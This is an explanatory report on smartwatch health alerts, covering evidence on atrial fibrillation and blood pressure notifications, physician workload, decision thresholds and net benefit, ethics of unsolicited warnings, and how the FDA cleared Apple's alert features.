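People with atrial fibrillation who use wearables receive more treatment than those who don't, though it's unclear whether the devices are the reason. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* (Wang, Nielsen and colleagues, 2021) compared 125 wearable users with 500 similar non-users at University of Utah Health over 90 days.

| Over 90 days | Wearable users | Non-users |
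|---|---|---|
| Had an ablation | 17.6% | 7.4% |
| Had an electric shock to restore normal rhythm | 14.4% | 8.4% |
| Telephone notes per person | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Average pulse, beats per minute | 75.0 | 75.8 |

The difference in ablations is about 10 extra procedures per 100 users. Rosman and colleagues also found that wearable users had more ablations, ECGs and heart ultrasounds over nine months, and somewhat more calls and messages to clinics.

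Wang and colleagues identified wearable users from notes in which a clinician mentioned a wearable. Clinicians are more likely to mention one when a patient's AF is causing trouble, and those patients are also more likely to need an ablation. Before matching, 9.8% of the wearable users had already had an ablation, compared with 1.6% of non-users. The matching balanced past ablations and many other traits, but it may not have accounted for how bad each person's symptoms were at the time.

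More procedures can be a good outcome if a watch shows that atrial fibrillation has returned and this leads to a treatment that helps. The similar pulse rates don't show whether the procedures helped, because an ablation can relieve symptoms without changing the average pulse much.

Results from randomised trials are more favourable. In the trial by Ahluwalia and colleagues, watch users had AF recurrences detected sooner and more often than patients with standard care, and had fewer unplanned hospital stays, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026). In *Home electrocardiogram telemonitoring for post-acute myocardial infarction care*, a trial of 180 heart attack patients, 28.6% of those with home ECG monitoring visited an emergency department, compared with 29.2% of the others. Quality of life was almost identical in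 the two groups at the end of the trial.

These trials were small and tested monitoring in people who were already heart patients. A healthy 40-year-old whose watch sends an alert has no planned follow-up, so the effect on visits could well be different.

Alerts can also lead families to seek care for their children. *Utility of smart watches for identifying arrhythmias in children* reports that some patients came to a specialist centre mainly because of a watch notification, although the researchers could not calculate a false alarm rate. In the Mayo Clinic review, 23 of the 264 patients were under 22, the minimum age for the alert.

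### People who feel calmer

In interviews, some people with AF say heart monitoring comforts them. A participant in *Patient Perspectives on the “Future Patient” Telerehabilitation Program for Atrial Fibrillation* missed the ECG device after returning it and said "being able to measure my heart rhythm was very reassuring". In *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making*, people without symptoms valued learning about episodes they would not have noticed. Another participant took more frequent episodes as a sign to cut down on alcohol, caffeine and stress.

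In *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, patients felt safe when the smartwatch software reported a normal result and anxious when it reported an abnormal one. They did not consider remote supervision essential, but thought it could reassure them after an abnormal reading.

Interviews can't show how common these feelings are, but they do suggest a problem with relying on average anxiety scores in trials. If a watch made 20% of wearers more anxious and another 20% calmer by the same amount, the average would not change. Researchers would need to report how many people became more or less anxious, as well as the average.

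Reassurance is also only useful if it is justified. Someone who gets no blood pressure alert may skip a cuff check they need. To measure that harm, a trial would have to count delayed or missed care, because a falsely reassured person would score well on an anxiety questionnaire. For people with a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator, a watch may add little useful information, because a clinic already monitors their heart through the implant, as Rosman explains in UNC Health Talk's *Heart Condition?*

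Some alerts lead to useful diagnoses, which may outweigh a period of worry. The extra cases of AF found in *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* may be an example, if they were dangerous enough to justify treatment.

### What physicians report

The American Medical Association's *AMA Multi-Country Study on Consumer Wearable Data in Clinical Practice* (2026) surveyed 2,222 physicians in the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom between January and March 2026. The association ran the survey with Medscape, a medical news and education company. Although only 3% of the physicians said they never reviewed wearable data, just 4% had made it part of their clinical workflow.

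The workload seems modest for most physicians so far. In the three months before they were surveyed, 16% had patients book visits at least weekly because of concerns about wearable data, and 21% had patients ask them at least weekly to review or discuss such data. A smaller survey, *Wearables in Wales*, found that 6 of 25 hospital consultants received a new referral related to wearables at least weekly, and 21 received one at least monthly.

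Even occasional requests to review wearable data can be hard to fit into an appointment. Only 14% of the primary care physicians in the American Medical Association's survey thought it very or extremely feasible to review the raw data during a routine visit. Physicians in the United States also receive no dedicated payment for this work, because the billing codes for remote monitoring don't cover consumer wearables.

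Physicians who had not built wearable data into their workflow rated several concerns from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (extremely concerned). Patient anxiety scored highest, at 3.3, followed by legal liability and time at 3.2 each. False positives scored 3.0. The survey also asked about false negatives, but its report gives no separate score for them. These scores reflect physicians' opinions and don't measure how often their patients were harmed.

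Liability was a serious concern for 53% of French physicians, 43% of American ones and 32% of German ones. This concern may lead doctors to order more tests after false alarms, because dismissing a correct alert could lead to a lawsuit, while ordering an unnecessary ECG carries little legal risk. The American Medical Association recommends that physicians talk to patients about false positives and false negatives and explain which kinds of alerts will lead to action.

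Some doctors may instead check too little. In the Welsh survey, 44% of the consultants had diagnosed AF from a patient's wearable data without further tests, and 91% of those then prescribed an anticoagulant or changed the patient's medication. That can be appropriate after a clear watch ECG, but not after a pulse alert alone.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings, or respond to them more slowly, after many false ones. It is best known in hospitals, where bedside monitors often sound when no action is needed. Watch owners might develop it too, but they receive far fewer alerts. A nurse may hear alarms throughout a shift, whereas only about 1 in 200 participants in the Apple Heart Study received an irregular-pulse alert in roughly four months. A single false alert is more likely to frighten a watch owner than to cause alarm fatigue.

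Alarm fatigue seems more plausible for people who get false alerts repeatedly, such as the Pulsewatch participant who had 13. Apple's blood pressure data suggest that false alarms tend to recur in the same wearers. Tran and colleagues think people may feel overwhelmed if they don't know how to manage alerts and can't stop them. But their study measured how participants felt, not whether they ignored later alerts, so it does not show alarm fatigue.

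Failing to act on an alert doesn't prove alert fatigue. Fewer than half of the people alerted in the Apple Heart Study had the video consultation, even though it was offered after their first alert. Those who didn't have it may have felt well, distrusted the watch or preferred their own doctor.

Researchers could test this better by following wearers over several alerts and recording whether they took an ECG, used a blood pressure cuff or contacted a doctor each time. They would also need to assign stricter or looser alert settings at random, because people prone to false alerts may differ from others in their health.

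How wearers respond to alerts could change which setting helps more people. Suppose a strict setting flags 70 of every 100 ill people, while a looser one flags 90 but causes ten times as many false alarms. If wearers acted on 80% of alerts at the strict setting but only 60% at the looser one, the strict setting would lead 56 ill people to act on a correct alert, and the looser one 54.

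## When should software send a health warning that nobody asked for?

Software should send an unsolicited alert when the chance that the person is ill exceeds H/(H + B), where H is the harm of a false alarm and B is the benefit of a correct alert. A false alarm that leads only to a cuff check does little harm, so a blood pressure alert is worth sending at a fairly low chance of illness, probably lower than the one Apple's threshold implies. At a chance that low, advising every adult to use a cuff would do more good than the alert, provided people followed the advice. Alerts that can lead to riskier treatment need a higher chance of illness and better evidence of benefit. People can disagree about H and B because alerts affect makers, users and health services differently.

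### The threshold probability

Pauker and Kassirer, two American physicians, developed this rule in the 1970s to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive it from the values of four outcomes, which can be restated for alerts:

| | Ill | Not ill |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | U₁ | U₂ |
| **No alert** | U₃ | U₄ |

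If p is the chance that the person is ill, sending the alert has an expected value of pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂, and not sending it has an expected value of pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄. The benefit of a correct alert is B = U₁ − U₃, and the harm of a false alarm is H = U₄ − U₂. Sending the alert is better when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H ÷ (H + B).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. If a correct alert does nine times as much good as a false alarm does harm, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The alert threshold is a score, so the maker has to find the score at which the chance of illness reaches that probability.

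Few people could put numbers on H and B directly. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) suggest an easier way to estimate their ratio, using the example of prostate cancer. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one serious cancer has a threshold probability of 10%, and so treats missing a cancer as nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. At a threshold of 20%, the ratio falls to four (*Extensions to decision curve analysis*).

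The threshold also depends on how well treatment works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of people an equally harmful side effect. For someone with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug would lower that risk by one percentage point, which only offsets the risk of the side effect, so 10% is the lowest risk at which treatment makes sense. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

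Few alerts lead straight to treatment, though. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets a lower threshold for testing and a higher one for treating without a test. A watch that asks its wearer to check their blood pressure with a cuff has to meet only the testing threshold. A device that calls an ambulance skips the test, but the benefit of a correct call is so large that the threshold for calling can still be low.

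Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same risk twice when a "disease" is mainly a risk of later events, as high blood pressure is. The benefit of finding high blood pressure, B, should be an average over everyone who has it, including the many who would never have a stroke. B then already includes the uncertainty about later events, so p should cover only the chance that the person's blood pressure is high.

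### Net benefit

The threshold probability can also be used to judge a whole alert system. Vickers and Elkin introduced a measure for this in 2006, called net benefit:

Net benefit = (correct alerts ÷ n) − (false alarms ÷ n) × (threshold probability ÷ (1 − threshold probability))

Here n is the number of people the software monitors, including those who get no alert. The last term is the threshold odds, which equal H/B and convert false alarms into the same unit as correct alerts. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so nine false alarms offset one correct alert. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 ill people in every 100 monitored with no false alarms.

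Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing any test with two simple alternatives, acting on nobody and acting on everybody. Acting on nobody always has a net benefit of zero. A test that does worse than either alternative is not worth using, however accurate it is.

Instead of sending blood pressure alerts to only some wearers, Apple could tell all of them to use a cuff. In the validation study, which compared the alert with a month of home cuff readings, 31.4% of participants had hypertension. Among 1,000 such people, the alert would correctly flag about 129 and falsely flag about 53. A message to everyone would reach all 314 people with hypertension, but also the 686 without it.

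| Threshold probability | Unnecessary checks that one found case is worth | Net benefit per 1,000, alert | Net benefit per 1,000, everyone told to use a cuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 127 | 278 |
| 10% | 9 | 123 | 238 |
| 25% | 3 | 112 | 85 |
| 50% | 1 | 76 | −372 |
| 75% | ⅓ | −30 | −1,744 |

The threshold probability is the lowest chance of hypertension that justifies a cuff check. If it is between about 23% and 71%, the alert does better than telling everyone to check or telling nobody. People who get an alert have about a 71% chance of hypertension, and people who don't have about a 23% chance. So if the threshold is below 23%, everyone should check, even without an alert, and if it is above 71%, nobody should, even with one.

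### Which side of 23% is a cuff check on?

A threshold of 23% implies that finding one person with hypertension is worth about 3.4 unnecessary checks. Most people would probably accept more than that, since a cuff check is painless and untreated hypertension can lead to a stroke. If a week of home readings takes an hour in total, a threshold above 23% would make sense only if finding a case were worth less than about four and a half hours of someone's time.

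Medical guidelines also imply a lower threshold. According to the University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?*, they recommend a blood pressure check every three to five years for adults under 40 with no other risk factors and every year for adults over 40. About 14% of American adults under 30 who are eligible for the alert have undiagnosed hypertension, so recommending checks for them makes sense only if the threshold is below 14%.

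A false alarm does more harm if it leads to a clinic appointment. Folmsbee, the Chicago clinician who worries about crowded clinics, would presumably set H much higher. So the threshold is probably well below 23% where people can check themselves at home, but it could be higher where they can't.

On these figures, telling everyone to use a cuff looks better than relying on the watch's alert. But the comparison assumes that people follow general advice as readily as a personal alert. At a threshold of 5%, telling everyone has about 2.2 times the net benefit of the alert, so the alert would do better if people were more than 2.2 times as likely to act on it as on general advice. For example, if 60% of people acted on the alert and 20% on general advice, the net benefit would be 76 per 1,000 for the alert and 56 for general advice. Real response rates could easily change which option does better.

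The two approaches can also be combined. Doctors can recommend a cuff to everyone, while the watch alerts some of those who ignore the advice. For people who would never check without a prompt, the watch should be compared with no alert, and it does better at any threshold below 71%. The combination stops helping if the lack of an alert leads people to skip a cuff check they would otherwise have done.

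The best policy can differ between age groups even if the threshold is the same. Suppose people should check their blood pressure if their chance of hypertension is at least 20%. The *JAMA* analysis estimated that people under 30 have a 47% chance after an alert and a 10% chance without one, so only those who get an alert should check. It estimated that people aged 60 or over have a 34% chance even without an alert, so all of them should check.

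### A good score with a bad threshold

A score can rank people well by risk and still lead to poor decisions, for example if it is poorly calibrated. A score is well calibrated if its stated risks match what happens, so about 20% of the people given a 20% risk turn out to be ill. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every risk estimate from a cancer model by ten. The ranking would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy he needed.

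A real prostate cancer model similarly had a lower net benefit than doing a biopsy on every man at raised risk, because it underestimated the risk. The model that ranks patients better is also not always the better calibrated one. *Decision curve analysis* describes a comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one that ranked men better was somewhat miscalibrated.

Calibration can fail when a maker applies a score to a group where the condition is more or less common. In one of the groups Apple used to develop its alert, 64% of people had hypertension, about twice the share in the validation study. If a maker calibrated a score on the first group, a reading that carried no information would indicate a 64% risk, when the correct figure for someone in the validation study would be about 31%.

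Even with perfectly calibrated risk estimates, makers would still have to decide where to put the alert threshold. Two makers could agree that a wearer has a 20% chance of hypertension but disagree about sending an alert, because they value false alarms and missed cases differently. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, distinguish accuracy, as measured by Youden's index, from usefulness, as measured by net benefit. Choosing the threshold that maximises Youden's index is right only if the threshold probability equals the prevalence. For a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, that choice would mean accepting 999 false alarms for each case found.

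Apple's hypertension alert is right 71% of the time on average, but that average includes people with very high scores. The threshold should be judged by the people who only just get an alert. They have roughly a 55% chance of hypertension if scores follow two bell curves of equal width, as assumed earlier to estimate how much the groups overlap. A threshold at that level makes sense only if one false alarm is slightly worse than one missed case, which is hard to justify when the next step is a cuff check.

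On the same assumption, a threshold probability of 20% would require a much lower score threshold. The alert would then catch about 87% of people with hypertension but also go to about 46% of those without it. At that threshold probability, its net benefit would be about 193 per 1,000, compared with 116 at Apple's setting and 143 for telling everyone to use a cuff, so a poorly chosen score threshold can lose much of a score's potential benefit.

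But Apple can reasonably defend its setting, because the looser one would alert nearly 6 in 10 wearers, who might soon stop taking the alerts seriously. The *JAMA* analysis represents 127 million eligible American adults, according to ConsultantLive. If all of them wore the watch, Apple's setting would alert about 22 million in the first month and the looser one about 73 million. A sizeable fall in response rates or a large rise in demand for appointments would cancel part of the gain.

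A decision curve, which plots net benefit against threshold probability, can't determine where to set the alert's threshold. Vickers and colleagues describe choosing the threshold from the curve as a common misunderstanding. Researchers should first work out a reasonable range of thresholds from the harms and benefits, then see whether the test helps within that range. The alert's advantage at thresholds between 23% and 71% is therefore no reason to choose a threshold in that range.

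### Varying the threshold with age and risk

If the same chance of illness should trigger an alert in everyone, the software needs less evidence from the sensor to alert people at higher risk. To reach a 50% chance of hypertension, a sensor reading would have to multiply the odds by about 6 for a typical adult under 30, but by only 1.2 for one aged 60 or over. Lin reports that a typical Apple alert multiplies the odds by 5.35.

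Apple's single threshold already has a similar effect, because older people with hypertension are more likely to get an alert than younger ones. Future versions may adjust for such differences directly. Apple's plan for changes, which the FDA cleared along with the feature, allows the software to use demographic data.

Adjusting only for prevalence would make the alert miss even more young people with hypertension, which is the main argument against it. They may have more to gain from an early diagnosis because they have more years of damage to prevent. That would raise B and lower their threshold probability. A good age adjustment would need to include both prevalence and benefit, and benefit is much harder to measure.

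A simpler option is to send alerts only to people at high risk. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* notes that screening for atrial fibrillation (AF) produces fewer false positives among people with a history of heart disease, and cites an estimate of 1 million false positives per 10 million people in the general population. That estimate seems far too high for background alerts, since only 0.52% of participants in the Apple Heart Study got any alert, which would be 52,000 people in 10 million. Targeting is still justified, but it is less urgent than the estimate suggests.

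### Repeated signals and second tests

Waiting for several abnormal readings reduces random errors, as the irregular-pulse alert shows, but it also delays the warning. The delay matters little for high blood pressure, which does its damage over years. A longer wait also excludes people who don't wear the watch regularly. Apple's blood pressure study counted only participants with at least 15 days of usable data, and Apple's plan for changes includes lowering the amount of data an alert requires. Alerts could then reach more people, but each average would contain more random variation.

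More readings from the same sensor don't correct a lasting error, so a different test is valuable. Suppose everyone who qualified for a blood pressure alert first took a second test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its errors were unrelated to the watch's. Of the 129 correct alerts per 1,000 people, 116 would remain, along with only about 5 of the 53 false alarms. The alert would be right 96% of the time, but 13 more cases would be missed.

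A watch can run a second test without the wearer noticing only if it has the second sensor built in, like the extra lights that Google's watch uses to look for a weak pulse. A cuff reading or a hand-taken ECG needs the wearer's help, and asking for one is already a kind of alert. Apple puts the second test after the alert. Its Health app has a log for cuff readings, which Apple says can help a doctor make a diagnosis and reassure people whose alert was wrong.

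The second test is worth doing at home partly because doctors rarely dismiss an alert without testing. Tradeoffs (2023) reports on a survey of 95 physicians by Demkowicz and colleagues. In 99.5% of cases, the physicians said they would respond to a watch's irregular-rhythm notification with at least one test, ranging from an ordinary ECG to a stress test. These are survey answers rather than records of real care, but they suggest H should include the cost of the tests an alert sets off.

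### Urgency, repeats, consent and wording

Software can make better use of a risk score with several levels of urgency than with a single alert, because different actions have different thresholds. For example, it might suggest a blood pressure check with a cuff within a month at a 20% chance of hypertension and recommend a doctor's appointment at 60%. This works only if people can tell the levels apart and follow the advice. Symptom checkers and chatbots tend to recommend too much care for minor complaints, which shows that the milder levels are hard to get right.

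There is a good case for limiting repeat alerts when false alarms cluster in the same people, as they seem to with Apple's blood pressure alerts, because a second alert then adds little new evidence. If the wearer has logged a week of normal cuff readings, the software could hold back further alerts for several months or require a higher score before sending one. Silencing them permanently would be a mistake, since blood pressure often rises with age. The small stroke study also supports a limit, because people who had several false alerts rated their health lower, but no trial described here has tested one.

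Apple's blood pressure feature and Google's pulse detection are both opt-in, so people can refuse alerts before they get one. But people can agree to a feature without understanding its errors. Boxall (2026), in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, cites a British poll of 2,000 adults in which 60% said they had looked at data from a wearable and not understood it. Making alerts opt-in also reduces the number of people whose illness they can detect, and those who decline may not be the ones at lowest risk.

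An alert's wording affects both H and B, because a frightening message does more harm when it is wrong and a vague one may not prompt the wearer to get checked. Google's watches now offer a monthly blood pressure report that may warn of high readings. The small print says the report is for "general wellness and informational purposes only", and Boxall argues that it does too little to explain how well the feature works. Boxall showed wearable data to several doctors, nurses and paramedics, who all called such devices unreliable. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that an alert should give the wearer something a clinician will accept, such as a week of cuff readings.

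A clearer message would state the chance of error and the next step. For people like those in Apple's study, it might read, "About 7 in 10 people who get this alert have high blood pressure. Check yours with a cuff twice a day for a week." The proportion should vary with the wearer's age. Apple ran eight studies of how people use the feature, which also covered the notification's wording, but its validation paper doesn't report how well participants understood the chance of error.

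### Do unsolicited warnings need a higher standard?

People who want a higher standard for these alerts compare them with public screening programmes. In a 1968 report for the World Health Organization, Wilson and Jungner set out ten principles for such programmes. *Newborn Screening for Primary Immunodeficiency Diseases* lists them. Among other things, the condition should be an important health problem with an accepted treatment and a suitable test, facilities for diagnosis and treatment should be available, and there should be an agreed policy on whom to treat.

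The blood pressure alert easily meets several of these criteria. Hypertension is common, has a long stage without symptoms and responds to treatment. The alert does less well on the suitability of the test, because it misses most cases, and on access to care where people can't get appointments. Atrial fibrillation alerts use a better test, but doctors still disagree about whom to treat when episodes are short and cause no symptoms.

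Later criteria place more weight on the person's consent. According to *What is a good health check?*, responsible screening must be voluntary, based on reliable information and fair in its use of shared health resources. Green and colleagues doubt that accepting a watch's terms is meaningful consent. They argue that selling alerts before the evidence supports them turns customers into research subjects.

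Some people would also rather not know. Danish general practitioners told Green and colleagues about patients worried by problems they had never noticed, and one said that such worries could take time from something more important. The philosopher DeBrabander objects more broadly to constant health monitoring and calls the ideal of perfection behind it "oppressive". If someone prefers not to know, even a correct alert may do them more harm than good. In that case B is negative, and no chance of illness is high enough to justify the alert for that person's own sake.

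The opposing argument is that many people would die preventable deaths if software waited for them to ask. People with undiagnosed hypertension usually have no symptoms to ask about, so a rule against unsolicited warnings would keep warnings from the people who would learn the most from them. Apple cites an estimate that about half of the more than 1.3 billion adults with hypertension worldwide don't know they have it.

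Scott and Thompson (2024), in *Notification! You May Have Cancer*, make a similar case for cancer alerts. Routine screening finds fewer than 10% of cancers, so most diagnoses depend on a person noticing a change and deciding to see a doctor. Some people delay because they worry about bothering the doctor, and an alert could give them a reason to go. In one study the paper cites, people bought more painkillers and indigestion remedies as early as eight months before they were diagnosed with ovarian cancer.

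Scott and Thompson also warn that because cancer is rare, even a very specific test would produce many false alarms. They expect these to cause far more anxiety than alerts for sleep apnoea or an irregular heartbeat. A rise in painkiller purchases may be a useful clue, but it would be a poor reason to tell someone they might have cancer. Scott and Thompson recommend combining signals with other information, such as health records, and deciding in advance who will support people after an alert.

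Supporters of wearables also appeal to user choice, saying the devices let people "take control of their own health", a claim Dinerstein quotes in a sceptical essay. Choice is a good reason to allow the alerts, but it doesn't show that they work. People can choose well only if they know how often an alert is wrong and what usually happens after one.

Each side's argument fits some alerts better than others. If the next step is a cuff reading at home, a maker can reasonably rely on an accuracy study and the existing evidence that treating hypertension works. If the next step could be a lifelong anticoagulant, accuracy isn't enough, because a correct alert may still do harm. *Ethical Challenges With Smartwatch-Based Screening for Atrial Fibrillation* (Predel and Steger, 2021) found no evidence that this screening improved people's health. Trials published since have found more atrial fibrillation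 but have not shown that watches prevent strokes.

The Danish LOOP trial did not rule out a worthwhile benefit from continuous heart monitoring, so Green and colleagues overstate the case when they cite it to call the benefits "likely to be a costly mirage". The uncertainty is still a reason to ask for a trial before promoting AF alerts to healthy people.

### Who should set H and B?

The same alert can have a different threshold probability for each party it affects. The values in this table are invented and in arbitrary units.

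| | Harm of a false alarm | Benefit of a correct alert | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Health service | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Maker | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| All three together | 28 | 163 | 15% |

In this example, the user wants early warnings because a cuff check is a small nuisance compared with a stroke. The health service also gains from preventing strokes, but it pays for the appointments that false alarms cause. The maker loses some goodwill with each false alarm and gains some with each correct warning. It pays for neither the appointments nor the stroke care, so its threshold for sending a warning has little to do with the total harm and benefit.

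Green and colleagues stress that patients, doctors and health services, not makers, bear the costs of follow-up. Apple's blood pressure threshold seems to err toward too few alerts, even though makers who don't bear these costs might be expected to send too many. This may be because customers notice false alarms, while most people the watch fails to warn never find out that it could have warned them. Avoiding the costs of follow-up may better explain why companies launch alerts at all than where they set the threshold.

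Users have a strong claim to set the personal part of H and B, since they bear the worry and the risk of illness. Djulbegovic and colleagues adjust the threshold to a person's values by giving the harms of treatment more or less weight. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a patient with young children may want to find any dangerous cancer early, while an older patient may be more concerned about avoiding a biopsy. A watch could offer a similar choice between early warnings with more false alarms and later warnings with fewer.

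Users can make that choice sensibly only if the maker publishes the error rates at each setting. Apple's validation paper mentions the receiver operating characteristic curve behind Apple's choice of setting but doesn't show it, so outsiders have to estimate the implied threshold probability from assumptions. Users also can't be the only ones to decide, because someone who chooses early warnings may need a clinic to sort out the false ones. A body responsible for the cost of care, such as a public health service, could set a minimum threshold and let users choose any threshold above it.

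## How do regulators judge the threshold of a medical alert?

Regulators check how accurate an alert is at the threshold its maker chose, but they set no minimum accuracy and don't ask the maker to publish its reasons for choosing that threshold. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Apple's irregular-rhythm alert even though the supporting study had missed its main goal. In 2025 it cleared Apple's blood pressure alert, which misses most people with high blood pressure, after Apple exceeded performance goals that are not in the public summary. European law classifies alerts by how much harm a wrong decision could do, but it also doesn't limit error rates.

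### The US routes

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The Federal Register's *Classification of the Photoplethysmograph Analysis Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022) explains that a new kind of device automatically starts in class III, the strictest, however low its risk. A maker can avoid the full approval process for that class by filing a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to put the device in class I or II. For class II, the FDA also writes special controls, conditions on testing and labelling that every later device of that kind must meet.

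Later makers can use the quicker 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective overall, but its technology and error rates can differ.

A regulator's first decision about a kind of alert shapes many later ones. The FDA's *Product Classification* database lists software that detects a lost pulse under the rule the agency created for irregular-rhythm alerts. The same special controls now apply to a rhythm alert that suggests seeing a doctor and a lost-pulse alert that phones for an ambulance.

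### The 2018 decision on irregular rhythms

The FDA received Apple's De Novo request on 9 August 2018 and granted it 33 days later. The resulting rule, 21 CFR 870.2790, covers non-prescription software that looks for irregular heart rhythms in photoplethysmography (PPG) data. In its order, the FDA (2018) named four risks and the measures that should reduce them.

| Risk | Possible harm | Required measures |
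|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Unnecessary medical procedures | Clinical, laboratory and software tests; labelling |
| Missed warning | Delayed tests or treatment | Clinical, laboratory and software tests; labelling |
| Poor pulse signal | Irregular rhythm goes undetected | Clinical and user tests; labelling |
| Misunderstanding or over-reliance | Ignoring acute symptoms, or changing heart treatment | User tests; labelling |

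The special controls specify what a maker must test but not how good the results must be. For example, clinical tests must "demonstrate the performance characteristics" of the algorithm under expected conditions of use, but the rule sets no minimum sensitivity, specificity or predictive value. Users must be able to operate the product from its labelling alone and know when to seek care. The labelling must summarise the clinical results and describe situations where the alert may work less well.

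Apple's evidence came from an early part of the Apple Heart Study. Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes 226 people who wore an ECG patch for about a week after receiving one alert. The main goal was for single one-minute pulse readings. Of the readings that the software classified as irregular, 66.6% coincided with atrial fibrillation (AF), with a lower confidence bound of 63.0%. The result fell short of the goal, which the FDA blacked out in the released file. If the agency compared the goal with the lower bound, as is usual, the goal must have been above 63%.

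The FDA relied on two other results instead. During the patch week, 57 people received another alert, and 78.9% of those alerts were right. Of all 226 people, 41.6% had AF at some point that week, according to an analysis added after the study.

Giving more weight to the alerts was reasonable, because wearers never see the individual readings. But Apple had set no goal for the alerts, so nobody had said in advance how many false alarms would be too many. The study also couldn't show how many people with AF the watch missed, since everyone in it had already had an alert. The FDA named missed warnings as a risk, yet its summary gives no sensitivity for the alert.

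The agency concluded, without giving figures, that the benefits of finding more AF "on a large scale" outweighed the risks of wrong results and misunderstanding. One benefit it listed was that the watch could identify people under 65 for further testing. Many of them would not need an anticoagulant even if the alert was right, so the agency probably saw more benefit in detection itself than later trials have shown.

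Apple also tested whether people understood the alert. It recruited 37 people, 16 of whom were concerned about their heart rhythm. They set up the feature, waited about an hour and then took part in a half-hour session in a simulated home. All but one said the absence of an alert would not affect their medical decisions. With so few people, the true share who would misunderstand could be as high as 14%. The session also came only about an hour after setup, while an owner might have chest pain months or years after reading the instructions.

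### The 2025 clearance of the blood pressure alert

The FDA received Apple's 510(k) application for its blood pressure alert (K250507) on 21 February 2025 and cleared the alert on 11 September. The predicate was Viz HCM, hospital software that looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. The FDA published Apple's summary, which compares the two products.

| | Viz HCM | Apple's blood pressure alert |
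|---|---|---|
| User | Clinician, by prescription | Member of the public |
| Signal | 12-lead ECG, analysed on request | Pulse at the wrist, analysed in the background |
| Sensitivity | 68.4% | 41.2% |
| Specificity | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Prevalence used | 0.2% | 31.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13.7% | 70.9% |

Apple's alert for high blood pressure wrongly flags 77 of every 1,000 people without the condition, while Viz HCM, which looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, wrongly flags 9. Apple's alerts are still right far more often, because high blood pressure is about 150 times as common as hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. If Viz HCM had Apple's sensitivity and specificity, only about 1% of its alerts would be right. The FDA therefore had good reason not to demand the same specificity from both products.

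The choice of predicate can still be criticized. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*, this class of software uses signals taken "as part of routine medical care", a description that poorly fits a watch worn at home. Watch owners also receive only a message, without the ECG that a cardiologist can check after a Viz HCM alert. Apple argued that the special controls for the class could address these differences, and the FDA agreed. A day after the clearance, the FDA gave the blood pressure alert its own product code.

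The FDA also appears to have made a mistake in its reasoning about Viz HCM. It called missed cases the primary risk, then said that the specificity was high enough to address them. But specificity doesn't measure missed cases, and Viz HCM misses almost a third of people with the condition.

#### Goals that the public can't see

One special control for this class comes close to a rule about thresholds. It requires performance goals to be "justified in the context of risks associated with follow-up testing". The maker therefore has to consider part of H, the harm of a false alarm, but the control doesn't mention B, the benefit that someone loses when the software misses their illness.

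The follow-up test for high blood pressure is only a cuff reading, so this control could have justified a looser threshold. If scores follow the two bell curves assumed earlier, an alert with 80% specificity would catch about 64% of people with high blood pressure instead of 41%.

Apple's summary says the alert "exceeded the pre-specified performance goals for sensitivity and specificity" but does not say what the goals were. If the lower ends of the margins of error had to exceed them, the sensitivity goal was below 37.2% and the specificity goal was below 90.6%. An alert that missed more than 6 in 10 people with high blood pressure could then have passed. The summary also says Apple chose the threshold on one part of its development data and locked the model before a final test on another part. This guards against a threshold that works only on the data used to choose it, but it doesn't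 show that the threshold balances missed warnings and false alarms correctly.

#### Subgroups, users and warnings

The special controls require enough data to estimate performance in important groups, but they don't require equal performance. In its summary, Apple called the higher sensitivity and lower specificity in older and heavier people "clinically acceptable" because these groups are at higher risk. That judgement weighs missed cases against false alarms, but nobody quantified the trade-off. After adjustment, Hispanic participants with high blood pressure were 41% more likely than others to get an alert (range of uncertainty 7% to 88%). Apple does not discuss that difference in the summary.

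The rules also require tests of whether users misinterpret the alert. Apple's summary says the results were satisfactory but gives no participant count or error rate, so it is less informative than the 2018 file.

Labels for this class must warn users that the lack of an alert is not a reason to skip follow-up. Apple's approved wording is that the absence of a notification "does not indicate the absence of hypertension". The warning is accurate but doesn't reach everyone, as patients showed when they told Jordana Cohen that their watch hadn't alerted them.

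### What Apple can change without asking again

Makers normally need a new 510(k) clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless a predetermined change control plan covers it. In the plan, the maker describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the original product. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency authorised such a plan for the blood pressure alert.

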